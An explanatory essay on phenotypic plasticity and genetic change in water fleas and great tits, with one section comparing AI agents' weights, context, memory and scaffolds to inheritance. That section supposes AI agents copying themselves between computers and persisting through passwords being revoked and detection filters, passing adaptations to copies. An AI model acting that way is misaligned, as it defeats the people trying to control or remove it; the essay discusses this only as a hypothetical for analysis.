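# Phenotypic plasticity versus heritable change in surviving rapid environmental change, in organisms and AI agents

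## What plasticity and heritable change are, in organisms and in AI agents

A population that cannot move away from a rapidly changing environment can survive in two ways. Its members can adjust during their own lives, or the population can change over generations because individuals with some inherited variants leave more offspring than others. The first way relies on *phenotypic plasticity*, the capacity of one genotype (the genes an organism carries) to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. The second is *heritable change*, a change in what descendants receive, which in organisms chiefly means their genes.

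Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* are the standard example of plasticity. *Daphnia cucullata*, a crustacean about a millimetre long that lives in European lakes, grows a tall helmet on its head when it detects chemicals that predators release into the water. Without those chemicals, an animal with identical genes keeps a short head. *Daphnia retrocurva* comes close to growing a helmet regardless of predators, since laboratory cultures keep their helmets over many generations. Its near relative *Daphnia parvula* has no helmet, and attempts to induce one with predator chemicals have failed, so the difference between these two species is probably genetic. Predator chemicals do make the *retrocurva* helmet larger still, and many real traits similarly combine genetic differences with plasticity.

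### A reaction norm in numbers

Water fleas can reproduce without sex, so a biologist can raise many genetically identical animals in different conditions and attribute the differences to the conditions. Laforsch and Tollrian (2004), in *Inducible Defenses in Multipredator Environments*, did this with one clone of *D. cucullata* from a German lake. They kept predators in mesh cages inside the beakers so that only their chemicals reached the water fleas, and after three to five weeks they measured helmets as a percentage of body length. Among animals 600 to 800 micrometres long, the helmet averaged 14.3% in clean water and 29.8% in water that held larvae of the phantom midge.

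Those two figures form a *reaction norm*, the trait a genotype produces as a function of the environment. Its slope, *b*, measures plasticity. With clean water coded as 0 and midge water as 1, the measured clone compares as follows with two imaginary lineages that do not respond to midge water.

| Lineage | Helmet in clean water | Helmet in midge water | Slope *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured clone | 14.3% | 29.8% | 15.5 |
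| Imaginary, always helmeted | 29.8% | 29.8% | 0 |
| Imaginary, never helmeted | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0 |

The chemical is a *cue*, the signal that triggers a plastic response. A cue is *reliable* if it predicts the conditions under which selection later acts, as this one does, at least for animals above a certain size. In the 600 to 800 micrometre class, midge larvae swallowed their prey in about 63% of attacks on short-headed animals and about 32% of attacks on helmeted ones. Below 600 micrometres, the helmet made no detectable difference to the larvae's success.

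The study *Uncovering Ultrastructural Defences in Daphnia magna* gives four conditions for an induced defence, such as the helmet, to evolve: predation varies but is sometimes severe, a reliable signal warns of it, the defence works, and the defence does more harm than good when the predator is absent. By the same reasoning, a permanent threat favours a permanent defence. *Pricklier with the proper predator?* (Diel, Rabus and Laforsch, 2021) likewise describes plastic defences as a common response to variable and unpredictable predation. Helmets are one of many plastic responses in *Daphnia*. The review *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* also describes changes in age and size at maturity, offspring size and swimming behaviour, with cues that come from fish and toxic algae as well as from invertebrate predators.

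### Optimum, lag and heritability

*Fitness* is an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring. The *optimum* is the trait value that gives the highest fitness in given conditions, and *B* is how far the optimum moves per unit of environmental change. The *lag* is the distance between a population's mean trait value and the current optimum.

Nobody has measured the optimum helmet for the clone above, so this example assumes it is 14% of body length without midges and 34% with them, which makes *B* equal to 20. When midges arrive, a plastic population with a slope of 16 moves from 14% to 30% within one generation and has a lag of 4 points. A population with no plasticity stays at 14% and has a lag of 20. In the model from *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010), fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum,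 so the second population's loss is 25 times as large as the first's (400 against 16).

Genes can close the rest of the gap if the trait is heritable. *Heritability*, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the genetic differences that make offspring resemble their parents. The simplest rule for its effect is the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the difference between the average trait of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population, and *R* is the resulting shift in the next generation. If the breeders' helmets are 2 points longer than average and *h*² is 0.5, the next generation's helmets are 1 point longer, and the plastic population's lag shrinks from 4 to 3. In a single clone *h*² is zero, because the animals have no genetic differences for selection to act on. The clone can respond to midges only by plasticity until mutation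 produces some genetic variation.

### Two claims about plasticity under rapid change

*Plasticity gives a population time for heritable change.* Heritable change takes generations, and a population is more likely to survive that long if its members' plastic responses are roughly in the right direction. If genetic change then restores growth in a population that would otherwise have died out, biologists call this *evolutionary rescue*.

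A population that plasticity has brought close to its optimum is under weaker selection, so its genes change more slowly. In the example above, selection towards longer helmets is about five times weaker in the plastic population than in the other. Chevin and colleagues accept this, but in their model the benefit of being closer to the optimum outweighs the slower genetic change. A slope *b* nearer to *B* therefore raises the critical rate of environmental change, the fastest sustained change that a population can survive in the long run. That result assumes that there is no *cost of plasticity*, meaning fitness lost by being able to respond, even when the response itself is right. Maintaining the senses and physiological machinery can impose such a cost. Chevin and colleagues cite a review which found these costs to be widespread but weak, and they regard the costs in wild populations as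 largely unknown.

*Plasticity fails outside the conditions under which it evolved.* Selection can shape a response only to conditions that ancestors met. Chevin and colleagues write that the reaction norm may take any shape beyond that range, although genes probably restrict which shapes are possible. The response will probably level off at a physiological limit in some traits, such as body size, which cannot increase forever. In other traits it might overshoot as the body's internal regulation breaks down. The cue can also become unreliable while the response works as before. For example, a water flea may grow a helmet in response to a chemical that no longer signals the presence of midges, which uses resources without any benefit.

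These claims can both be true, but they are in tension. A population most needs time when change is rapid, which is also when conditions are most likely to leave the familiar range. Whether plasticity helps in a given case therefore seems to depend on how far conditions have moved and whether the old cue still predicts what comes next.

### Plasticity is itself inherited

Growing a helmet in midge water does not alter an animal's genes, but the ability to grow one depends on them. Disabling either of two genes in a helmet-forming clone greatly reduces the helmet it grows in response to the cue. Genotypes within a species also differ in how they respond. Carter, Lind and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of a predator-induced, nonlinear reaction norm*, exposed 12 clones of another water flea, *Daphnia pulex*, to seven concentrations of midge chemical, including zero. This species grows small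 spikes on its neck, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. They used mothers from the third laboratory generation to remove the effects of earlier generations' experience in the pond.

The response followed an S-shaped curve, so a single slope describes it poorly. Clones from a pond whose main predators were midges reached an average score of 74, and half of their response appeared at 0.13 microlitres of extract per millilitre. Clones from a pond with both fish and midges reached 55 and needed 0.42 microlitres per millilitre for half of their response. Since there were only two ponds, the cause of the difference is uncertain. The experiment does show that clones differ genetically in the strength of the response and in their sensitivity to the cue, and selection needs this genetic variation to change a reaction norm.

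However, this change may be constrained. Clones that responded to less of the chemical also tended to respond more strongly, so selection on either property would change the other too. Carter and colleagues found no significant genetic variation in the steepness of the curve, which leaves selection little to act on. Over many generations, selection can also remove the need for a cue, a process called genetic assimilation.

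Parents sometimes pass on more than genes. *D. cucullata* mothers that live with the midge chemical bear young with longer helmets, and continue to do so for several broods after moving to clean water. The difference is gone in the mothers' grandchildren if the whole line has stayed in clean water since the move. This looks like plasticity that carries over into the next generation and then fades. In AI agents, the equivalent of a mother's influence can last much longer.

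### The parts of an AI agent

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text a small piece at a time, based on the text it has received so far. Its *weights* are the numbers, adjusted by training, that determine how it responds to any input. They normally stay fixed while people use the model. The *context* is the text and other input the model works from during one run, and it is lost when the run ends unless something stores it. The *prompt* is the part of the context that a user or developer supplies, such as a question or standing instructions that open every run. *Stored memory* is text or data that outlasts a run, in a file or database outside the model. A *scaffold* is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. An *AI agent* is a model that takes actions towards a goal inside a scaffold.

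*In-context adaptation* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its context while its weights stay fixed. For example, if a user shows a model three dates rewritten in an unfamiliar format, it will usually rewrite a fourth the same way. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, compare this with plasticity in the water flea. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, combines its fixed weights with a context to produce an output, much as a water flea's fixed genotype combines with a chemical cue to produce a helmet or a short head. They add that training the weights gives a transformer its capacity to learn from context, as evolution gave rise to plasticity.

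Ku and colleagues claim only a similarity of function. Training, for example, does not need a population. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights to reduce errors, whereas natural selection sorts among variants that already exist. This arguably makes "genotype" a loose name for weights, but the name fits in one important respect, because copies of a model start with the original's weights.

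That fact suggests testing each part of an agent by asking whether a descendant receives changes to that part. A descendant of an AI agent is a later agent that starts from a copy of it, altered or not. Two runs of one model are more like two animals of the same clone than like parent and offspring, unless something passes from one run to the other. Ku and colleagues cover only weights and context. The other rows below extend the test to the rest of the agent, and their biological counterparts are looser.

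| Part of the agent | Proposed biological counterpart | Does a descendant receive a change in it? | Clean or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Genotype | Yes, if it starts from a copy of the changed weights | Clean |
| Context of one run | Cues met during one lifetime | No, unless something stores it | Clean |
| In-context adaptation | Plastic response, such as the helmet | No | Clean |
| Prompt | A cue if written for one run; closer to a gene if reused | Only if later agents start from the changed prompt | Ambiguous |
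| Stored memory | A mother's influence on her young, with no fixed time at which it fades | Only if later agents read it | Ambiguous |
| Scaffold | Inherited machinery of the body | Yes, if the descendant runs on the changed version | Ambiguous when many agents share one scaffold |

An agent may discover partway through a job that a website rejects more than ten requests a minute, and slow down accordingly. This is in-context adaptation, and the next run starts without knowing the limit. The change becomes heritable if the agent saves a note about the limit to a file and the scaffold loads that file at the start of every run, so that later agents receive the discovery, but not if nothing ever opens the file.

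When a note does reach later agents, the result is *Lamarckian inheritance*, in which descendants receive what an individual acquired during its lifetime. A water flea, by contrast, cannot write its helmet into its genes. The inherited note still works through plasticity, because it enters the new agent's context and helps only if the model's fixed weights let the agent use such text well.

When a company updates a shared scaffold that runs on its own servers, every agent that uses it changes at once, including parents and their descendants. This looks more like a change in the environment than like inheritance. When an agent copies its scaffold to another machine with modifications, the process is much closer to biological inheritance.

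### Why the question arises for AI

Some researchers fear that AI agents could start copying themselves from computer to computer and form populations that persist while people try to remove them. Those people would revoke the agents' passwords, close the accounts that pay for computing, and build filters that detect the agents' behaviour. Each new countermeasure would change the agents' environment, and the change might come quickly.

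This hypothesis concerns populations that may never exist, and people disagree about whether selection would affect them much. If it were right, the biological questions of how far each agent could adjust within a run and how much of that adjustment its copies would receive would carry over fairly directly.

Copies with identical weights would resemble a single clone of water fleas. Heritability would be zero for any trait that depended on weights alone, and a countermeasure that the model could not handle in context would probably defeat every copy in the same way. Selection could act only on differences that came from notes, prompts and scaffolds, or from agents that altered the weights they passed on.

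## Great tits and an earlier spring: plasticity under gradual change

The optimal helmet for the water fleas changed once, abruptly, when the midges arrived. A warming climate shifts an optimum a little every year, so even a population that has almost caught up must keep changing or fall behind again. The great tit (*Parus major*), a common songbird, is one of the best-studied animals facing such gradual change.

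Biologists have monitored great tits nesting in boxes in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, since 1947. The parents feed their chicks largely on caterpillars, especially those of the winter moth, which are plentiful for only a short time each spring. Females have to lay their eggs weeks before this food appears. In warm springs, the caterpillars come out earlier and females also lay earlier. The plastic trait is the date of the first egg, and the cue is the temperature in early spring.

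### How a constant lag arises

Chevin and colleagues start with a simple case in which one feature of the environment, such as spring temperature, changes at a constant rate η (eta). If η is in degrees per year and a generation lasts *T* years, the temperature rises by η*T* degrees per generation. Three things happen in every generation.

1. The optimum moves by *B* × η*T*.
2. Plasticity moves the population's average trait by *b* × η*T* without any genetic change. This leaves a shortfall of |*B* − *b*| × η*T*, where the bars mean the size of the difference regardless of its sign.
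3. Selection shifts the average genetic value towards the optimum by γ × lag × *h*²σ².

In the third step, σ² is the variance of the trait, so *h*²σ² is the heritable part of it. γ (gamma) is the strength of *stabilising selection*, or how steeply fitness falls on either side of the optimum. This step is the breeder's equation again, with a selection differential *S* that grows in proportion to the lag.

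When the warming starts, the population is at its optimum and selection is weak, so genetic change does not make up the shortfall. The lag grows, and a larger lag means stronger selection. Eventually the genetic change in each generation equals the shortfall that plasticity leaves, and from then on the population follows its optimum at a constant distance:

lag = |*B* − *b*| × η*T* / (γ × *h*²σ²)

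A population can follow its optimum at a constant distance and still die out, because the distance lowers everyone's fitness. If r_max is the rate at which a perfectly adapted population would grow, the actual growth rate *r* is

*r* = r_max − γ × lag² / (2*T*)

The population shrinks if *r* is below zero, so the largest lag it can bear is √(2 r_max *T* / γ). Setting the constant lag equal to this limit and solving for η gives the critical rate of environmental change:

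η_c = (*h*²σ² / |*B* − *b*|) × √(2 r_max γ / *T*)

Doubling the inherited variance doubles the critical rate, but r_max must quadruple to have the same effect. Longer generations lower the critical rate. Stronger selection raises it, even though selection works through deaths and failed broods. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that weak selection lets a population fall far behind its optimum before genetic change matches the pace of the environment, and by then average fitness may be too low for the population to persist. They add that very strong selection is also harmful, because it removes many individuals that differ only slightly from the optimum. The formula above omits this effect because it treats r_max as fixed.

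The population in this model dies out because all of its members, even the best adapted, have low fitness. A shortage of genetic variation usually has little to do with it, at least until the final collapse. The population cannot recover because the optimum keeps moving while its numbers fall. After a single sudden shift, however, a population can decline for a while and still catch up.

### Why weaker selection does not cancel the benefit

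Plasticity enters the formula only through |*B* − *b*|. Suppose it covers half of the optimum's movement. Genetic change then has to supply only the other half in each generation, which takes selection half as strong, so the constant lag is half as long. Since the loss of fitness grows with the square of the lag, it falls to a quarter, and the critical rate doubles. If plasticity itself lowers r_max, the gain is smaller.

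The same formula has two consequences for the great tits. A plastic response that overshoots the optimum does as much harm as one that falls short by the same amount. And as *b* approaches *B*, the critical rate rises without limit, which cannot be true of any animal. Chevin and colleagues assume that the plastic response and the optimum both change linearly with the environment, however far it moves, and the result depends heavily on that assumption when the two slopes are nearly equal.

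### The formula applied to Wytham Woods

Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, estimated every term in the formula for the Wytham great tits.

| Symbol | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *h*²σ² | Inherited variance in laying date | 2.62 days² |
| γ | Strength of stabilising selection on laying date | 0.0061 |
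| *T* | Generation time | 1.81 years |
| r_max | Growth rate of a perfectly adapted population | 0.49 per year |
| *B* | Movement of the optimum | −5.30 days per °C |
| *b* | Plastic response | −4.98 days per °C |

The slopes are negative because spring events happen earlier in warmer years. To estimate *b*, Vedder and colleagues compared the laying dates of the same female in springs of different temperatures, using 1,874 females that bred at least twice between 1960 and 2010. A female's genes do not change from one spring to the next, so a slope within females reflects plasticity. They also compared females that had experienced different average temperatures and found a similar slope of −4.31. If genetic change had contributed much to the population's response, the two slopes would have differed more.

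Vedder and colleagues based *B* on the date by which half of the season's winter moth caterpillars have dropped from the trees to pupate, which biologists at Wytham have recorded in most years since 1961. They used this date as the peak of the food supply and assumed that the best laying date stays a fixed number of days ahead of it. For γ, they counted how many young from each brood later bred in the wood, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to these counts across 8,646 laying dates.

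With these values, the critical rate is (2.62 / 0.32) × √(2 × 0.49 × 0.0061 / 1.81), or 0.47°C a year. Climate projections for the area gave an average rise in spring temperature of 0.030°C a year under high greenhouse gas emissions, so the birds appear to have a more than fifteenfold margin. If the plastic response were zero, the shortfall would be 5.30 days per degree instead of 0.32, and the critical rate would be 0.028°C a year. That is just below the projected rate under high emissions, but above the rates under medium emissions (0.025) and low emissions (0.021).

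The largest lag this population can tolerate is about 17 days. The table compares the two cases at a warming rate of 0.030°C a year. The critical rates and the shares in the last row come from Vedder and colleagues, and the lags and growth rates follow from the equations above.

| | Measured plasticity | No plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Critical rate | 0.47°C a year | 0.028°C a year |
| Constant lag | 1.1 days | 18 days |
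| Growth rate at that lag | 0.49 per year | −0.06 per year |
| Share of simulations with a critical rate below 0.030°C a year | 0.1% | 60% |

Vedder and colleagues call the shares in the last row the probability of extinction. They ran 100,000 simulations, in each drawing *h*²σ², γ, *T*, *B* and *b* at random from the range of error around each estimate, and counted how often the critical rate fell below 0.030. For the case without plasticity, they fixed the shortfall at 5.30 and drew only *h*²σ², γ and *T*. The probabilities therefore reflect uncertainty in the estimates, but not chance events such as a run of cold springs.

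The two cases also differ less than a 500-fold difference in risk suggests. Without plasticity, the population is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small change in any estimate would move it above or below. A plastic response of only 0.3 days per degree would bring the critical rate back to 0.030.

Selection closes only about 1.6% of the lag in each generation, so the lag takes a long time to become constant. By the same equations, a population without plasticity that started at its optimum would be about 10 days late after 90 years of warming at 0.030°C a year, and it could still grow. It would pass the 17-day limit after roughly three centuries, when the temperature had risen by about 10°C. The 60% figure is therefore relevant to whether the birds could keep up with such warming indefinitely, but it is little help in judging whether they would survive to 2100.

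### Birds with longer generations

Low inherited variance limits how fast birds like great tits can change genetically. Vedder and colleagues used an estimate of this variance based on a heritability of only 0.03, and they suspect that many higher estimates mistake the effects of shared surroundings for those of shared genes. Kopp and Matuszewski judge that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than about 0.1 standard deviations of a trait per generation. Great tits without plasticity would need about 0.05 to keep pace with warming of 0.030°C a year, which is below that limit but slightly more than the Wytham estimates allow.

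Longer-lived species have even lower critical rates. Across 13 bird species, r_max is almost inversely proportional to generation time, so the critical rate is too. A bird with ten-year generations but the great tit's inherited variance and strength of selection would have a critical rate of about 0.095°C a year if its plastic response fell short of the optimum's movement by 0.32 days per degree, and about 0.006°C a year if it had no plasticity. It could keep up with warming of 0.030°C a year only if that shortfall were no more than about one day per degree.

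Vedder and colleagues doubt that such a close match is common. They cite an analysis of British data in which secondary consumers, the animals that eat plant-eaters, had advanced their timing only about half as fast as the species below them in the food chain. If the birds responded at half the required rate, the great tit's critical rate would be about 0.057, which is still enough, while the ten-year bird's would be about 0.011.

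### A second projection for the same birds

Simmonds, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *Phenological asynchrony*, reached a less comfortable result for Wytham. Their model follows a population year by year and tracks the distribution of hatching dates among its females. It has no constant lag and no formula for a critical rate. Each female's date is the sum of a genetic part, fixed for life, and a part that changes with spring temperature. Four functions, fitted to records from 1961 to 2010, determine who survives, how many young join the breeding population, how a surviving female's date changes, and what date her daughters inherit. Rain, winter temperature, crowding and the winter supply of beech nuts also affect the outcome.

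Simmonds and colleagues ran this model to 2100, 1,000 times for each of three emission scenarios, with different simulated daily weather in each run. Warming by the end of the century was between 1.1 and 2.9°C in the low scenario and between 2.4 and 6.4°C in the high one. They projected the date of the caterpillar peak separately from the birds' dates, and measured lateness from the ideal hatching date, about 13 days before that peak.

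In the first 30 years, projected spring temperatures were similar to those already recorded, and plasticity kept the birds close to the ideal date. As springs grew warmer, the birds fell further behind the caterpillars. Under low emissions, their average delay increased by at most five days for most of the century. Under high emissions, some populations were hatching their chicks up to two weeks after the caterpillar peak by 2100.

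| Emission scenario | Simulated populations that died out by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% |
| Medium | 3.8% |
| High | 17% |

Every simulated population whose average lateness exceeded 24 days in its worst year died out, and the risk rose steeply from about 21 days. The population also went extinct when Simmonds and colleagues kept the caterpillars seven days too early every year for 50 years, with average weather. The seven-day result is the better comparison with the 17 days above because both concern a persistent mismatch, and by that comparison the birds in this model are much more fragile.

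As the mismatch grew, the rate of genetic change increased significantly in over 60% of the runs under high emissions, typically around 2072. But over the whole period and across all scenarios, genetic change moved hatching earlier by a median of only 0.005 days a year, compared with 0.12 for plasticity. In this model, plasticity gave the birds several more decades, but too little genetic change occurred in that time to replace it.

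Population size was a poor early indicator of extinction. Warmer winters and changes in spring rainfall improved survival and breeding at first, so the simulated populations grew while the mismatch was developing. Most of the extinctions came after 2075.

### Why the two projections differ

The two studies differ most in their slopes. Vedder and colleagues estimate that the optimum moves 5.30 days per degree and the birds 4.98, while Simmonds and colleagues estimate that the caterpillars move 6.38 days and the birds 4.35. The birds fall short by 0.32 days per degree in the first study and about 2 in the second, although both use largely the same records.

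Much of this seems to come from the choice of cue. Vedder and colleagues used the average temperature from 15 February to 25 April for both species. Simmonds and colleagues searched for the period that best predicted each species' timing and chose maximum temperatures from 22 February to 20 May for the caterpillars and from 4 March to 10 May for the birds. They caution that the two resulting slopes are not directly comparable, although both temperatures rise by almost the same amount in their projections.

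This hardly matters within the range of past springs, because a shortfall of either size is small compared with the ordinary variation between years. But both studies extend their straight lines to springs warmer than any on record, where the shortfall grows with each additional degree. Vedder and colleagues acknowledge that oaks, caterpillars and birds may each respond differently to such heat, in which case the close match would not last. Their estimates are also uncertain. The two slopes have standard errors of about 0.5 days per degree, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.75 if the errors are independent, and a true shortfall of 1.5 days per degree would not be surprising.

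However, the slopes do not explain everything. With a shortfall of 2 days per degree, the formula gives a critical rate of about 0.07°C a year, still more than twice the projected warming. The extinctions in the second study also depend on its birds' low tolerance for lateness, on variation in spring from year to year, and on warming concentrated late in the century. Vedder and colleagues point out that the formula may underestimate the importance of plasticity because it assumes that the optimum moves smoothly, and plasticity is the only defence against changes that come and go within a generation.

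Neither model settles how much lateness harms a population. In a Dutch population of great tits, the plastic response is weaker than at Wytham, and a calculation like Vedder and colleagues' gave a more pessimistic result. Yet how well the birds' timing matches the caterpillars' has hardly affected that population's growth. One reason may be that when fewer young birds leave the nest, those that do face less competition afterwards. Simmonds and colleagues include crowding in their model and still find extinctions, but they hold immigration at a fixed proportion, give the birds no alternative prey, and leave out evolution in the caterpillars.

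### What the birds have done so far

Newer records provide a partial test. López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, analysed more than 12,000 breeding attempts at Wytham from 1965 to 2023. Temperatures between mid-February and early June rose by 1.88°C in total, or 0.032°C a year, close to the rate Vedder and colleagues took from the high-emission projection. Laying moved 16.5 days earlier and the caterpillar peak about 16 days earlier. The mismatch between chicks and caterpillars did not change, and neither did the average temperature the birds experienced while laying, incubating and raising chicks.

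These results fit the smaller shortfall somewhat better. Cole, Regan and Sheldon (2021), in *Spatial variation in avian phenological response to climate change*, found that maximum temperatures in early spring rose by 2.6°C between 1961 and 2020. A shortfall of 2 days per degree would have made the birds about five days later relative to the caterpillars, but both moved earlier by a little over two weeks. The evidence is not decisive, because the estimate for each species has an error of two or three days over the 60 years, and birds can adjust the length of incubation after laying. Simmonds and colleagues would also expect the birds to have kept pace for these 60 years, since their simulated birds fall seriously behind only in springs much warmer than those so far.

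Laying advanced much more in some parts of the wood than in others. Across 964 nestboxes, Cole and colleagues found an advance of about 7.5 days in the slowest quarter and 25.6 days in the fastest. The health of nearby oaks predicted part of the difference. Over the 60 years, laying advanced by about 20 days among healthy oaks and about 15 among the sickliest. Sick oaks did not come into leaf later than healthy ones, so the birds did not simply time their laying by their own trees. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether poor oaks deprive females of the food they need to start laying or disturb the cues they use. In either case, the slope *b* depends on local conditions as well as on genes, and a decline in the oaks could flatten it.

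Laying early also increases the risk of cold weather during nesting. In *Phenotypic plasticity increases exposure to extreme climatic events that reduce individual fitness*, Regan and Sheldon (2023) counted unusually cold days at Wytham, defined as the coldest 5% relative to the average for the month. Such days were about twice as common between 1965 and 1975 as they have been since 2010, but birds are now more likely to experience one during incubation or the first week after hatching because they breed earlier in the year. Pairs that experienced no such days in that first week had an 88.6% chance of raising at least one chick that left the nest, compared with 78.1% for pairs that experienced four or more.

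Regan and Sheldon suggest that this exposure may be a cost of plasticity. The formula has no term for this cost because it measures a laying date only by its distance from an optimum set by the caterpillars. The risk may continue to grow as long as the birds keep laying earlier, although better survival later in life could offset it.

Wytham may also be an unusually favourable case. *Global warming modifies the seasonal distribution of clutches* reports that Visser and colleagues found earlier breeding in only five of the 13 European great tit populations they compared.

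### When the change speeds up

Vedder and colleagues used an average rate of warming for the period from the late twentieth century to the late twenty-first. Real warming may accelerate, and Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, extended the model to cover this. In their version the environment at time *t* is

ε = η × (*t* / t_max)^α

where t_max is the length of the simulation. With α = 1 the change is steady. With α = 2 it accelerates, and by the end it runs at twice its average rate. With α = 0.5 it is fastest at the start and then slows down. The total change is the same in every case. They counted a population as extinct if fewer than one individual remained or if the population was still shrinking when the simulation ended.

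When the average rate was the same, populations tolerated steady change better than accelerating or decelerating change. Decelerating change was the most dangerous, which makes sense because it is fastest at the very beginning. When Greenspoon and Spencer instead gave all the trajectories the same maximum rate, decelerating change became the least dangerous. The fastest stretch that a population has to get through seems to matter most, and the average rate doesn't show how fast that stretch is.

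If spring warming at Wytham accelerated as in the α = 2 case, an average of 0.030°C a year would mean 0.060°C a year towards the end. That is far below the critical rate of 0.47, but close to the 0.07 that follows from the steeper caterpillar slope. The full lag would take many decades to develop at that rate, but a population with little margin would depend on the warming slowing in time.

More inherited variance and more plasticity both protected the simulated populations. Tolerance rose in direct proportion to inherited variance, but with plasticity it rose slowly at first and then ever more steeply as *b* approached *B*, as the formula implies. The protection from inherited variance also appeared to depend more on the shape of the environmental change, probably because a plastic response follows the environment immediately, whereas selection acts only once a lag has built up.

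Greenspoon and Spencer also modelled *transgenerational plasticity*, in which offspring respond to conditions that their parents detected, as young *Daphnia cucullata* do with their helmets. Under smooth change, it prevented extinction almost exactly as well as ordinary plasticity. The parents' information is one generation out of date, but under steady change it is wrong by the same amount each generation. Genetic change can correct that constant error once, and afterwards the population follows its optimum at the same distance as before.

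When Greenspoon and Spencer added random fluctuations to the environment, the parents' experience became a poorer guide to what their offspring would face. Plasticity within a single lifetime then became clearly better at preventing extinction than plasticity based on the parents' experience.

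## A single sudden shift: what the models predict

When an optimum jumps once and then stays constant, as the water fleas' did, a shrinking population can still recover if heritable change reduces its lag behind the new optimum before the last animals die. Kopp and Matuszewski consider models of such a jump well suited to species that invade a new region or whose habitat suddenly deteriorates.

### One jump, four populations

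Suppose 1,000 animals are perfectly adapted when their optimum jumps by 10 units. At its optimum the population would grow at a rate of 0.2 per generation, the strength of selection γ is 0.02, and the inherited variance is 2. With these invented values, the equations behind the gradual-change formula reduce to two rules:

growth rate = 0.2 − 0.01 × lag²

next generation's lag = 0.96 × this generation's lag

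Each generation, selection reduces the lag by a fraction equal to γ times the inherited variance, which is 0.02 × 2, or 4%. The population is multiplied each generation by *e* raised to the growth rate, so it shrinks when that rate is negative, which happens when the lag exceeds √20, or about 4.5 units.

Without plasticity, the lag starts at 10 and the growth rate at −0.8. The population falls to 449 animals after one generation, 38 after five, and 6 after ten. In generation 20 the lag drops below 4.5 and the decline stops, with about 2 animals left. In the equations, those two then rebuild the population to 1,000 by generation 64. A real pair would probably die out first, through bad luck or because so few animals carry too little genetic variation to keep adapting.

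The next table adds a plastic response, which occurs as soon as the optimum jumps and does not change afterwards. It moves the animals part of the way to the new optimum, except in the last row, where it moves them away from it.

| Plastic response | Lag after the jump | Growth rate in the first generation | Lowest number of animals | Genetic change in the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
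| None | 10 | −0.80 | About 2 (generation 20) | 0.40 |
| 40% of the shift | 6 | −0.16 | About 550 (generation 8) | 0.24 |
| 60% of the shift | 4 | +0.04 | No decline | 0.16 |
| 20% in the wrong direction | 12 | −1.24 | Below 1 after 8 generations | 0.48 |

A plastic response that covers less than half of the shift turns near-certain extinction into a moderate dip, from which the population recovers in 18 generations. Doubling the inherited variance would help much less, since a population without plasticity would still fall to about 38 animals. Plasticity helps more because the loss of growth depends on the square of the lag and is worst at the start, when plasticity can already shorten the lag but genetic change has not had time to accumulate.

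The size of the starting population also matters. If 100,000 animals had faced the jump without plasticity, about 190 would have been left at the lowest point, which might be enough for the population to recover. Kopp and Matuszewski cite an analysis by Gomulkiewicz and Holt that reached the same general conclusion, that evolutionary rescue requires a large initial population and a shift that is not too severe.

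### Plasticity slows the genes down

A good plastic response slows genetic change, as in the helmet example. The last column of the table shows this for the first generation. Over the first 20 generations, genetic change moves the trait by 5.6 units in the population without plasticity, 3.3 units where plasticity covers 40% of the shift, and 2.2 units where it covers 60%.

The population whose plastic response goes in the wrong direction changes fastest genetically and is also the first to disappear. Kopp and Matuszewski explain why the speed of adaptation is a poor guide to survival. Genetic change depends on relative fitness, or how much better some individuals do than others, while population growth depends on absolute fitness, or whether the average individual replaces itself. When a population's traits are far from what the new environment favors, its members differ widely in fitness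 but their average fitness is low, so the population can evolve quickly while it shrinks.

Genetic change also stops before it covers the whole shift in a plastic population. If plasticity covers 40% of the shift, genetic change eventually supplies the missing 6 units and plasticity keeps supplying the other 4. The trait is then at its optimum, so selection does not replace those 4 plastic units with inherited ones. Any theory in which inherited change eventually accounts for the whole shift must therefore assume that plasticity has some further disadvantage.

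### When plasticity itself evolves

The example keeps the plastic response fixed, but slopes can evolve, as the genetic differences among the *Daphnia pulex* clones suggest. In the geneticist Russell Lande's 2009 model, selection can change both the slope of the reaction norm and its *elevation*, the trait value a genotype produces in the old average conditions.

In those old conditions, genotypes with different slopes look almost the same, because there is little for them to respond to. But after a shift of 10 units, a genotype whose slope is 0.1 steeper than another's produces a trait 1 unit larger. A variance in slope of only 0.02 adds 0.02 × 10², or 2, to the trait's inherited variance, which would double the variance in the example above.

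Adaptation in Lande's model then has two phases. First, selection favours steep slopes, so plasticity increases and the average trait quickly comes close to the new optimum. Afterwards, the slope slowly declines while the elevation rises, and inherited differences gradually replace the plastic response. Lande called this second phase *genetic assimilation*, in which a trait first produced in response to a cue becomes inherited and appears without it.

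The slope declines because conditions in his model keep fluctuating around their new average, and the cue predicts these fluctuations imperfectly. A steep slope also makes the trait respond more strongly to the cue's errors. The best long-run slope is proportional to the cue's reliability, and the slope rises above that value during the first phase.

Chevin and Lande published a related model in 2010, separate from their work with Mace on gradual change, that also tracks population size. The model holds conditions constant before and after the jump and gives plasticity a cost, which pushes the slope back down. Plasticity makes survival more likely unless the cost is high. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, argue that these assumptions matter a great deal, because the original theory of genetic assimilation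 includes neither fluctuations nor a cost.

### Waddington's fruit flies

That theory comes from the British biologist Conrad Waddington. In an experiment he published in 1953, he exposed developing fruit flies to heat, and some grew wings that lacked a small vein. He bred from those flies and repeated the process each generation. Eventually some of their descendants lacked the vein without any heat.

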